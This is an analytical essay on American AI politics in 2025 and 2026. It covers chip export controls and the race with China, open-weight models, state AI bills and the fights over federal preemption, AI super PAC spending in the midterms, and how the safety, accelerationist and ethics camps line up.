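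Chinese companies continued to publish strong models, and by July 2026 Moonshot's latest Kimi model was worrying U.S. officials again. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), which draws on Axios's reporting, officials considered limits on government purchases, security warnings and regulatory pressure to discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning them. A year earlier, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, which would have cut off American access to their technology unless the government granted a licence.

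A week later, 25 technology companies, including Nvidia, published an open letter arguing that American leadership depends on open models, as Prior reports in *Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) And Tech Giants Push For Open-Weight AI* (2026). But White House support was limited. Its August list of 15 technologies critical to national security included crypto but not open-weight AI, according to Stan's *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (2026).

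An accelerationist who dislikes gatekeepers should object when a government discourages people from using Kimi, but one who mainly wants American companies to win may welcome the discouragement. Both could have supported the Action Plan because it didn't require a choice between opposing gatekeepers and helping American companies win.

Meyers (2026) asks in *Where the Weight Lies* whether a government could enforce a ban on open weights. It could stop its own agencies from using a model and forbid cloud companies from hosting it, but it would have much more trouble removing copies from private computers, especially abroad.

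### Beating China by regulating, or by not regulating

Justen writes that nearly everyone in Washington agrees on "beat China," and that the phrase therefore settles very little. Because people use it to defend opposite policies, he suggests asking which policy a speaker is using it to promote.

David Sacks and other members of the Tech Right argue that regulation would slow American companies and let China catch up. OpenAI made the same case in March 2025, when the White House asked for ideas for the Action Plan. It wanted relief from state AI laws and the right to train on copyrighted work, which it presented as a matter of national security. If Chinese developers could use such data and American ones couldn't, it warned, "the race for AI is effectively over".

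Safety advocates answer that sensible rules help America win because people adopt technology they trust. Their more direct argument is that a law requiring companies to guard their models' weights would protect the American lead, even if it slowed the companies a little. If Chinese spies can steal a model's weights, the billions of dollars spent training it also help a competitor.

China's experience weakens the claim that regulation makes a country lose the AI race. Wasil and Durgin quote a 2024 Chinese standard that calls for AI services to suspend a user who enters three illegal or "unhealthy" requests in a row, or five in a day. DeepSeek and Moonshot progressed under Chinese content rules, which shows that regulated companies can compete at a high level. But such rules may burden companies less than extensive safety testing would, so the comparison doesn't show that companies could stay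 competitive under every American proposal.

AI Now rejects the AI race with China as a reason for policy. In *Artificial Power*, Brennan and colleagues argue that the race framing lets companies present their commercial interests as the nation's and win public support for their expansion. If the need to beat China overrides every objection, a nurse's complaint about faulty hospital software will be dismissed before anyone has examined the software.

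### Selling chips to win, or withholding them

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Since January 2025, the government has tightened and loosened the restrictions several times.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration sets limits on chip exports to most of the world |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a licence to sell China the H20, which Nvidia had designed to meet earlier limits |
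| May 2025 | It scraps Biden's worldwide limits before companies have to comply |
| August 2025 | It agrees to license H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Trump says he will allow sales of the faster H200 in return for 25% |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department begins to consider H200 licences case by case |
| November 2026 | The Commerce Department restricts Chinese companies' remote use of American chips in other countries |

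In May 2025, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure. He said they had helped cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95% to 50% and pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Sacks defended H20 sales on similar grounds, arguing that if Nvidia left, its Chinese rival Huawei would have the whole Chinese market and could use the profits to compete abroad. He wanted as much of the world as possible to run on American technology.

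Security hawks think selling advanced chips to China gives away America's main advantage. In July 2025, 20 of them, including Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, asked the administration to block sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China again. Anthropic agrees. In a January 2025 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that access to millions of chips could decide whether China caught up with the United States. A year later, at Davos, he compared selling China advanced chips to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

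The two sides disagree about what happens to the Chinese chip industry when Nvidia sells more chips there. Suppose Nvidia sells *S* units of computing power, and a share *d* of them replaces chips that Chinese buyers would otherwise have bought from Huawei. China's total then rises by (1 − *d*)*S*. The hawks' argument depends on a low *d*. If Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand, it will sell everything it makes anyway, so *d* is close to 0 and almost every American chip adds to China's total. Sacks's argument depends on a high *d*. If Huawei has chips to spare, *d* could be close to 1, and sales would hurt Huawei without giving China much more computing power.

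So far the H200 has been a poor test, because China has hardly bought any. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reported that the chips Washington had licensed were still not selling in September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that there was "a paucity of orders" as China tried to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

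Offering China good chips neither kept it dependent on Nvidia, as Sacks had hoped, nor gave it the large increase in computing power that the hawks feared. But China still wants better chips. Roytburg lists looser controls among Xi Jinping's main requests during Xi's visit to Washington that September. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that more restrictions would only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient. Nvidia has long argued the same, and both it and the commentators have an obvious reason to want the controls gone.

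Chinese companies can also rent American chips that stay outside China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that sells Chinese companies computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. American authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed also diverted Nvidia chips to China. In 2025, Anthropic cited cases of smugglers hiding chips in fake pregnancy bumps and among live lobsters, and Nvidia dismissed the stories as "tall tales". Huang resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

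Days later, on 16 November, the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access. Data centres abroad that serve companies from China and some other countries must now identify who uses their chips. Sellers also need new licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. The rule's stated aim, quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), is to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models on American chips.

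At the end of 2026, the Trump administration was allowing the sale of one good chip to China while trying to stop Chinese companies from renting others. Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was slow to act against Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said, "I understand both sides of it." Many in Congress want to go further. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and one Senate proposal would have the government track chips after their sale.

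### Agreement instead of a race

Amodei wants export controls partly because a longer American lead would leave more time for safety work. MIRI and Eli Lifland doubt that any likely lead would be long enough, so they want China to agree to stop or slow down too.

A simple calculation shows how much this choice depends on the risk of extinction. Suppose the American government values extinction at 0, losing the race at 40, both countries holding back at 80, and winning at 100. Suppose also that the probability of extinction is *p* if either country races. If China holds back, racing is worth 100(1 − *p*) to the United States and holding back is worth 80, so racing is better only if *p* is below 20%. If China races, joining in with an even chance of winning is worth 70(1 − *p*) and staying out is worth 40(1 − *p*), so joining is better at any *p* below 100%.

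If China sees the choice in the same way and *p* is below 20%, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. An agreement would need penalties harsh enough to deter cheating. Above 20%, each would hold back if it were sure the other was doing so, and reliable inspections might be enough. As *p* approaches 100%, winning becomes worth almost nothing, which is why MIRI cares so little about who wins. The values are invented, and different ones would move the threshold, but they show how two people can disagree about China because they disagree about *p*.

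Some Chinese scientists share the safety camp's fears. Wasil and Durgin quote a Peking University paper that calls catastrophe the default result of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University joined Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in a 2024 statement comparing the task ahead to Soviet and American efforts to avoid nuclear war. Because Wasil and Durgin searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, their collection can't show how common such views are in China. Beijing's 2023 governance initiative, however, called for sharing AI technology on open-source terms, which would make the signatories' red lines impossible to enforce.

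The two governments discussed AI several times in 2026. Trump and Xi talked about guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing. In September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for what China's commerce ministry called the countries' first dialogue on AI. Bessent proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. That same week, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and wrote "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" online.

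Amodei proposed to the UN Security Council that countries start with a rule they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to check each other's compliance. Sam Altman told the Council that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Pakistan's representative warned that measures taken in the name of safety must not become a way to deny other countries technology. Export controls and an international agreement may therefore be harder to combine than Amodei's plans suggest.

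Trump and Xi agreed that month to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) called it AI throughout. More seriously, nobody explained which incidents would count or what either side would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthrough, but said analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

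The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans must always take part in major military decisions involving AI.

None of this sets the limits that MIRI and Lifland want on how powerful an AI either country may build. It does weaken the claim that China will never discuss AI risk, although talking about incidents is much easier than letting foreign inspectors into data centres. Bessent said the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect the military agreement, but also that American companies needed to keep their lead.

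### Where premises run out

The safety camp's caution about open weights follows directly from its central argument. If a model could help cause a disaster and nobody can recall it, publishing it is reckless. Support for export controls requires the further belief that an American lead would make AI safer. MIRI's argument implies limits on chips everywhere, including in America. Anthropic shares with the security hawks the idea that democracies must win, which does not follow from the danger of extinction.

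It also suits Anthropic, which competes with cheap Chinese models and needs chips that Nvidia might otherwise sell to China. But commercial interest can't be the whole explanation. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership, and Amodei has said that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue.

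Accelerationists' distrust of central control predicts support for open weights and, if they apply it consistently, for free trade in chips. It doesn't predict enthusiasm for national victory, which came with the Tech Right and its allies in government. Nvidia's positions on open weights and chip trade match its commercial interests, since Chinese customers would buy its chips, and so would companies everywhere that wanted to run open models themselves. Huang may have believed his case against export controls, but he had a commercial reason to make it whether or not he did.

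The AI ethics camp's suspicion of the race with China follows from its concern about concentrated power, since companies use the race to ask for subsidies and exemptions. Its position on open weights is harder to predict from that concern, because open weights can weaken a monopoly but also leave victims with nobody to sue. People in the camp who lean towards openness may be influenced by where they work. Margaret Mitchell, for example, joined Hugging Face, whose business depends on people sharing models. The camp's premises provide almost no basis for deciding whether Nvidia should sell the H200 chip to China. Someone who wants less surveillance could oppose the sale because of what the Chinese police might do with the chips, or could see the ban as another favour to American technology companies.

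## Who sided with whom in American fights over AI law

Since 2024, American disputes over AI law have forced people in all three camps to take sides, even when their opinions about AI are mixed. The disputes have also drawn in political figures outside the camps, from Senator Bernie Sanders on the left to Steve Bannon, a former strategist to President Trump, on the right.

### SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that nearly turned the safety camp's argument into law. It would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, submit to outside audits, and be able to shut down every copy they controlled. If a model helped cause a catastrophe, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon, the state's attorney general could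 have sued its developer.

Most people took the side their camp would suggest on SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, co-sponsored the bill, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed it. Andreessen Horowitz, Meta and Yann LeCun opposed it. Opponents argued that it would hurt start-ups and that the threat of lawsuits would deter developers from publishing open models.

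The AI companies' positions were harder to predict. Sam Altman had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, but OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should set the rules for the most powerful models. Elon Musk supported it, although it would have applied to his own company, xAI. Anthropic withheld its support until legislators softened the bill, partly by limiting the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. Dario Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

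The bill did not address biased software, surveillance or working conditions, so the AI ethics camp had little reason to campaign for it. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, he objected that it singled out models for their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them to make important decisions. Many in the AI ethics camp could have accepted that objection. Newsom also warned that smaller models might prove just as dangerous.

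Newsom asked a group of experts for alternatives and signed a milder law, SB 53, a year later. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. *The Age of AI Anxiety* (Tran, 2025) calls it a pragmatic compromise between the camps, with protection for whistleblowers, lighter duties than SB 1047 and a fund for public computing. Major companies still opposed it, but Anthropic endorsed it. Some opponents of SB 1047 also endorsed or at least praised it, including Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. Opponents like Ball seem to have objected more to the burden of SB 1047 than to its premise.

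### A vote of 99 to 1

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Its supporters, including David Sacks and Senator Ted Cruz, argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down and help China. But Congress had no national AI law ready to replace the state ones, so the clause would mostly have removed rules rather than unified them.

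The safety and ethics camps both opposed the moratorium. Amodei called it too blunt in the *New York Times*, and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute testified against it in Congress. Some Republicans objected too. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the bill, which passed by a single vote, but later said she had not known it contained the moratorium and would have voted no if she had.

In the Senate, Cruz rewrote the clause so that states regulating AI would lose federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for such laws and for child safety, but then decided the exceptions were too weak and proposed removing the clause. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

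The 99–1 vote to remove the moratorium is nearly useless as evidence about ideological packages, because almost all senators voted the same way. Even Cruz voted for removal once he had lost. If senators were evenly split on another question, such as whether AI threatens human survival, the correlation between their answers and their votes could not exceed √(1/99), or about 0.10, however closely they connected the two issues. The bargaining before the vote is more informative, because it shows that Blackburn might have accepted preemption with better exceptions and that others would not have accepted it at all.

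### Preemption by other routes

In November 2025 Sacks and his allies tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. More than 290 state lawmakers signed letters opposing the move, Justen reports, and congressional leaders left preemption out of the bill.

Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" rules. It also told two federal agencies to develop standards that might override state law. A president cannot cancel a state's law by order, so the order's effect depends on judges, the agencies and how much states need the money. Sacks stood beside Trump at the signing. Bannon called the order "entirely unenforceable" and accused the "tech bros" behind it of driving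 Trump's supporters away from him.

Bannon had opposed all three attempts. His allies against the moratorium included Greene and the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, but also Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, two of the Senate's most left-wing members. Justen calls this a "horseshoe coalition", after the idea that the far left and far right curve towards each other.

The members had different reasons. Bannon called the moratorium a giveaway to Silicon Valley, which much of Trump's base has long distrusted. That base also worries that AI will take jobs, harm children and undermine religious and family values. Hawley wants audits of algorithms and copyright protection for artists, while Sanders has proposed a "robot tax" to pass some of the gains from automation to the workers it displaces. Greene stressed states' rights. Paul, a libertarian who usually wants less regulation, could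 object to Washington overruling the states even if he didn't want any state to regulate AI.

Such a coalition is much better at stopping a law than at writing one, because an opponent needs only one reason to vote no. Suppose three unrelated objections to preemption each persuade 40% of legislators. Only 0.6 cubed, or about 22%, have no objection, so about 78% vote no, even though no single objection has majority support. A replacement law faces the same problem, because each faction can reject it for its own reason.

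### The money in the midterms

Both sides of the preemption fight spent heavily on the November 2026 congressional elections, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) sorts the groups by belief as well as by party.

| Groups | Main backers | What they want | Results in November |
|---|---|---|---|
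| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna ($25 million) | Light regulation under one federal law that overrides the states | Lost all three of its competitive races |
| Public First | Anthropic, Amodei and Anthropic researchers | Binding rules for the most advanced AI | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | To make AI money politically toxic | Every candidate they opposed lost |

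By Gage's count, AI groups had spent $72.3 million on federal races by 6 November. Leading the Future and its allies, on the industry's side, spent $27.9 million, and the safety and populist groups opposing them spent $44.4 million, though much of that also came from an AI company. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 seats. The figure of $250 million that circulated after the election includes $170 million from crypto groups (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

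Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the company barred the nonprofit from spending its donations on election campaigns. Amodei separately gave $1 million of his own money to Public First, which could spend it on campaigns.

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York that June. Alex Bores, a state legislator running for Congress, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on advanced AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge, using election filings, puts the two networks' combined spending on the race slightly lower, at $21.3 million, out of $50.7 million for all primaries. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

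It then became more cautious. The model for groups of this kind is Fairshake, a crypto super PAC that punishes a few opponents and gives money to likely winners in both parties. Backing likely winners earns gratitude and produces an impressive record. White found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite this year, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future likewise spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5% of direct spending by AI groups had gone to contested general-election races.

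The largest exception was South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

### Did AI decide anything?

Democrats won both houses of Congress and took more than 40 House seats from Republicans, which makes every group's record hard to interpret. Public First tried to build support in both parties, but its candidates' results split neatly by party. The Democrats it backed who won included Wiener, who will take the San Francisco seat of Nancy Pelosi, an opponent of SB 1047.

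The populist groups had the best record, with eleven wins from eleven attempts. Both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the eleven attempts covered only ten targets, nine of them Republicans. If the national swing gave each of the nine a 90% chance of losing anyway, and the races were independent, all nine would lose 39% of the time even if no one had spent any money. Races move together in a wave, which makes a clean sweep even more likely. Gage also warns that the effects of the money and the wave are hard to separate.

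Candidates thought AI was worth talking about. *The AI Election* (2026), an analysis by Tech Oversight, which campaigns against large technology companies, found Democratic advertisements about technology companies in 136 federal and gubernatorial races, at an estimated cost of $60 million. It counted only two that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. The advertisements usually linked the companies to living costs or corruption, but some dealt with children's safety, software that denies health care, or the dangers of AI itself.

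In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But a voter can say that about several issues at once, and Hashim (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026) thinks AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures.

Those local measures give the clearest result, because voters were deciding directly on data centres. They went against the industry in 40 of the 41 measures, with Harwood, North Dakota, the only exception. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, describes the public as angry and united. Voters were united against data centres, but a resident can reject one because of electricity bills or noise without objecting to the software it runs.

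### A fourth package?

The populists stayed active after the preemption fights. In September 2026, Sanders and Bannon both attended the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington hosted by the Future of Life Institute. Representative Greg Casar won loud applause there for proposing to "ban AI systems that are too powerful for humans to control" (Janssen 2026, *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*). He and Sanders were about to introduce a bill against developing superintelligence. Bannon had signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence a year earlier.

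Left and right populists therefore agree on more of the six issues than a temporary alliance against one clause would require. They want to regulate AI companies, they oppose preemption, they care about present harms to workers and children, and some of them now share the safety camp's fear of superintelligence. Hawley and Warren have also both criticised chip sales to China. The populists reach these positions from a single premise, that a few rich companies should not decide how everyone else lives, which applies whether AI is overhyped or about to surpass us. This premise resembles the ethics camp's argument about power but doesn't include that camp's doubts about the technology.

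Gage nonetheless lists "AI Populists" and "MAGA Populists" as separate factions, and the elections support this. The left-wing groups raised money from Democratic donors and teachers' unions and spent it almost entirely against Republicans. People on the populist right who disliked AI companies had no spending group of their own. Both sides want to restrain the companies, but the left would use unions and taxes, while the right wants to protect families and national sovereignty. Rules against algorithmic discrimination would probably divide them quickly, since many conservatives regard such rules as political interference with software.

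The best description is two populist packages that overlap on AI. The overlap has lasted since mid-2025, through three attempts at preemption, so it is more than a coincidence. But the agreement has mostly been about what to stop. Janssen noted that the House members who opened the September conference were divided over how to regulate AI, and doubted that the enthusiasm would lead to concrete action.

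The new Congress will test this. Hashim expects a law in early 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models, with narrower preemption than the FRONTIER Act, an existing bipartisan bill. It would still need Trump's signature. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the pressure to deliver results to fracture the Democratic Party, because many different types of Democrats won.

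### One statement, several complaints

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The share sale raised more than $81 billion, a record. The statement's signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". By 24 November it had over 1,000 signatories, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

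The signers of the MisAnthropic Statement included Nate Soares of MIRI, who wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, who wants to speed up its development. Émile Torres, who thinks both men's movements belong to one dangerous ideology, also signed, as did Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the head of the Authors Guild and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said, "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything" (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*).

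The wording let Verdon and Soares both accuse Anthropic of contradicting itself, even though they disagree about the danger. The sentence about AI escaping human control describes what Anthropic warns about, so Verdon could sign without believing the warning. Soares believes it and could sign because Anthropic is building such AI anyway.

The complaint that Anthropic lobbied for "self-serving regulation" is even more open to interpretation. The Center for AI Safety says the company lobbied to weaken safety bills, which would make the rules too lax. Accelerationists usually complain that the rules would be too strict. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) reports their charge that people who warn of catastrophe are a front for companies seeking to crush rivals through regulation. A company could do both by softening the rules that bind it and supporting ones that hurt smaller competitors, but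 a signatory needed to believe only one of the two complaints.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, has a good reply to the accelerationists' version. He points out that the leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts without ties to those companies are just as concerned. This is strong evidence that the fear is sincere, but not that Anthropic's lobbying was disinterested.

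The statement's last sentence condemns an attempt to amass power "in the name of the greater good". Torres has spent years attacking effective altruists for such reasoning, e/acc began by mocking them, and MIRI denies that good intentions make a superintelligence any safer. Anthropic's roots in effective altruism make it an unusually convenient target for all three. An open-source advocate might object to its closed models, and a novelist to its training data.

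The accelerationists could sign the statement without endorsing a pause, an audit or a licence, because it contains no policy. The 2023 letter did call for a pause, and the "Stochastic Parrots" authors rejected it. The accelerationists who signed in 2026 came from e/acc and the open-source world. The site's list of prominent signatories includes neither Andreessen nor Sacks.

The signatories also kept fighting each other. Tyler Johnston, who runs a group that monitors AI companies, signed alongside Verdon. Two months earlier, he had accused industry insiders and political groups of promoting claims that fear of AI is a sophisticated "psyop" (Johnston 2026, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*). Hashim expects a bill that would require government approval for the most powerful models. If Congress takes it up, Soares is likely to call it too weak, and Verdon is likely to call it tyranny.

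## How many dimensions separate the camps

Soares and Verdon would attack the same bill from opposite sides, which fits the usual picture of politics as a line with an extreme at each end and compromise in between. Accounts of the AI debate often use such a line, but two common versions each leave out a camp. Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* describes the 2023 boardroom fight at OpenAI as apparently a debate between two schools, "doomers" and accelerationists, which omits the AI ethics camp. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) criticise the other line, from AI ethics to AI safety, which omits the accelerationists.

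### Three camps, six issues

The table gives each camp's usual position on each issue and the main splits.

| Issue | AI safety | Accelerationist | AI ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk level | Extinction is a serious risk; estimates range from a few per cent or less to above 90% | Extinction is very unlikely; some post-humanists would accept machines replacing people | Extinction is a distraction or a remote risk; some groups take long-term risks seriously |
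| Timelines | AGI is probably near, though the argument for caution doesn't require it | Split: many expect AGI soon, but LeCun doubts current methods | AGI is a vague goal, and current methods are unlikely to reach it |
| Present harms | Real, but less important than extinction | Exaggerated, or a matter for existing law | The first priority |
| Regulation | Binding limits; split between a worldwide ban and rules for building carefully | As little as possible; liability instead of permission | Binding rules for companies and bans on the worst uses |
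| Open weights | Wary of releasing dangerous models; some think openness matters little | In favour; some nationalists make an exception for Chinese models | Split: openness allows outside checks but can leave nobody accountable |
| China | Split: keep a lead through export controls, or agree to stop | Win the race; split over chip sales, and post-humanists have little reason to care | The race is an excuse for corporate power; no clear view on chips |

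Risk estimates vary widely within the safety camp. *Three camps in AI x-risk discussions*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a large group of "worriers" whose estimates run from less than 0.1% to more than 90%. Some think pushing ahead with AGI research is the only way to develop the tools for controlling AGI, while others call that reckless. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, divides the camp into people who would race to superintelligence "safely" and people who would not race at all. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, a post about this division, complains that most of effective altruism's money and influence is on the racing side.

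The ethics camp has a smaller split on the same issue. AlgorithmWatch accepts that long-term risks deserve attention but objects to making AGI the sole focus, a milder position than calling warnings of extinction a sales pitch.

On China, one person may hold two positions that are in tension. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI governance narratives* (2026) describes it as strange that many leading figures want both to slow AI down and to beat China, since slowing down calls for worldwide restraint and beating China calls for speed. Amodei reconciles them by treating America's lead as time for safety work.

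### Why one line fails

The three camps can't be placed on a single line, because in three rows of the table a different camp disagrees with the other two each time. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, observes that different debates put different camps on the same side. The safety and ethics camps say too little regulation is a greater danger than too much, while the accelerationists disagree. The safety camp is the only one that says extinction should be a priority. All but the ethics camp say something like AGI will arrive within five years.

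If a single dimension explained the camps' answers, the camps could be placed on a line, and each question would split the line at one point, with everyone on one side answering yes and everyone on the other answering no. A split can separate the camp at either end from the other two, but it cannot separate the middle camp from both its neighbours. The ethics camp cannot be in the middle, because it answers the question about AGI differently from the other two. The safety camp cannot be there because it differs from the others on extinction, and the accelerationists cannot because they differ on regulation. One dimension therefore cannot account for all three sets of answers.

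Opposite ends of a single dimension sometimes unite against the middle. Soares and Verdon might both oppose a compromise bill, Soares because he wants more regulation and Verdon because he wants less. But when MIRI and an accelerationist both expect AGI soon, they share the same forecast, so a one-dimensional model can't explain their agreement in the same way.

The question about AGI is the weakest part of the argument. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that Yann LeCun considers large language models a dead end, and a commenter on the LessWrong post cites him as a "booster" who thinks AGI is a long way off. If most accelerationists agreed with LeCun, the question would separate only the safety camp from the other two, and a line with the ethics camp in the middle would fit all three sets of answers. Asking whether machines will ever match human intelligence avoids this problem,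 because LeCun, Andreessen and MIRI all expect that they will, while much of the ethics camp doubts that the goal makes sense.

The three-sided view also explains why LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell took the same side in a public debate for different reasons. In Toronto in June 2023, they opposed Yoshua Bengio and Tegmark, who argued that AI research poses an existential threat. LeCun and Mitchell shared a side only because of how the organisers had worded the question. According to the LessWrong post, their arguments were strong separately but hard to reconcile. LeCun expected great benefits and thought engineers would solve the problems along the way. Mitchell doubted that AI could threaten humanity's existence in the near term and worried more about lost jobs and disinformation.

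### Why two dimensions may not be enough

A second dimension solves the problem, because any three points that do not lie on one line form a triangle, and a straight line can separate any corner from the other two. But three camps will always fit on a two-dimensional map, whatever they believe, so the fit is no evidence that two dimensions are enough to describe the individuals in them.

Splitting the safety camp into MIRI and Anthropic makes the test harder. These two, the accelerationists and the ethics camp can be placed at the corners of a square. MIRI and Anthropic share one side because both give priority to extinction risk. Anthropic and the accelerationists share another because both want companies to keep building more capable general-purpose AI. There are seven ways to divide four groups into two blocs, and a straight line across the square can produce six of them, including the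 one that isolates Anthropic, as the MisAnthropic Statement did.

The seventh division pairs opposite corners of the square, with MIRI and the accelerationists on one side and Anthropic and the ethics camp on the other. The camps could divide this way over whether it matters greatly who builds the first superintelligence. MIRI says it doesn't because everyone would die whoever built it, and the post-humanists of e/acc have little reason to care. Anthropic and the ethics camp would say it does, since Anthropic fears authoritarian states and the ethics camp fears big companies. Representing this division along with the other six would take a third dimension. If the Tech Right spoke for the accelerationists, however, only MIRI would say no, and two dimensions would be enough.

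This exercise places whole groups by their arguments. Describing individuals could take more dimensions, or individuals could vary mostly along one, and the only way to find out is to survey them.

### Rival maps

The LessWrong post calls its third side "realists" and defines them by their worry about powerful people using AI. That definition groups Timnit Gebru and the scholar Kate Crawford, who fear large technology companies, with the policy analysts Klon Kitchen and Michael Lind, who fear America's foreign enemies. A policy that strengthened American technology companies against China would ease Kitchen's worry and worsen Gebru's.

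One commenter wants separate scales for the danger of extinction and the danger of concentrated power, because Bengio worries about both while Yudkowsky seems fairly relaxed about the second. Another replies that Yudkowsky may care about power as much as anyone but care about extinction more. The post also has no obvious place for Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who warn about AI while building it.

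Another commenter suggests a grid, with one axis for how fast AI is approaching AGI and one for how risky it is. The corner for people who think AI is neither approaching AGI quickly nor very risky looks almost empty. The economist Robin Hanson may belong there, but most people who think AI isn't a big deal don't spend their time arguing about it. Justen's definition excludes them, since members of his tribes must see AI as "something larger than a new tech product".

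In *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, Schneier and Sanders (2023) call the factions doomsayers, reformers and warriors. The doomsayers and reformers are roughly the safety and ethics camps. Schneier and Sanders openly sympathise with the reformers. The warriors talk about national security and competition with China, some from conviction and some for money. Treating them as a separate faction gives nationalism the importance it has since gained in Washington. But accelerationists have no faction of their own. Schneier and Sanders discuss the investor Reid Hoffman's call to speed technology up under the same heading as Altman's and Zuckerberg's calls for regulation, so one can't infer much about which laws someone wants from the fact that they are a warrior.

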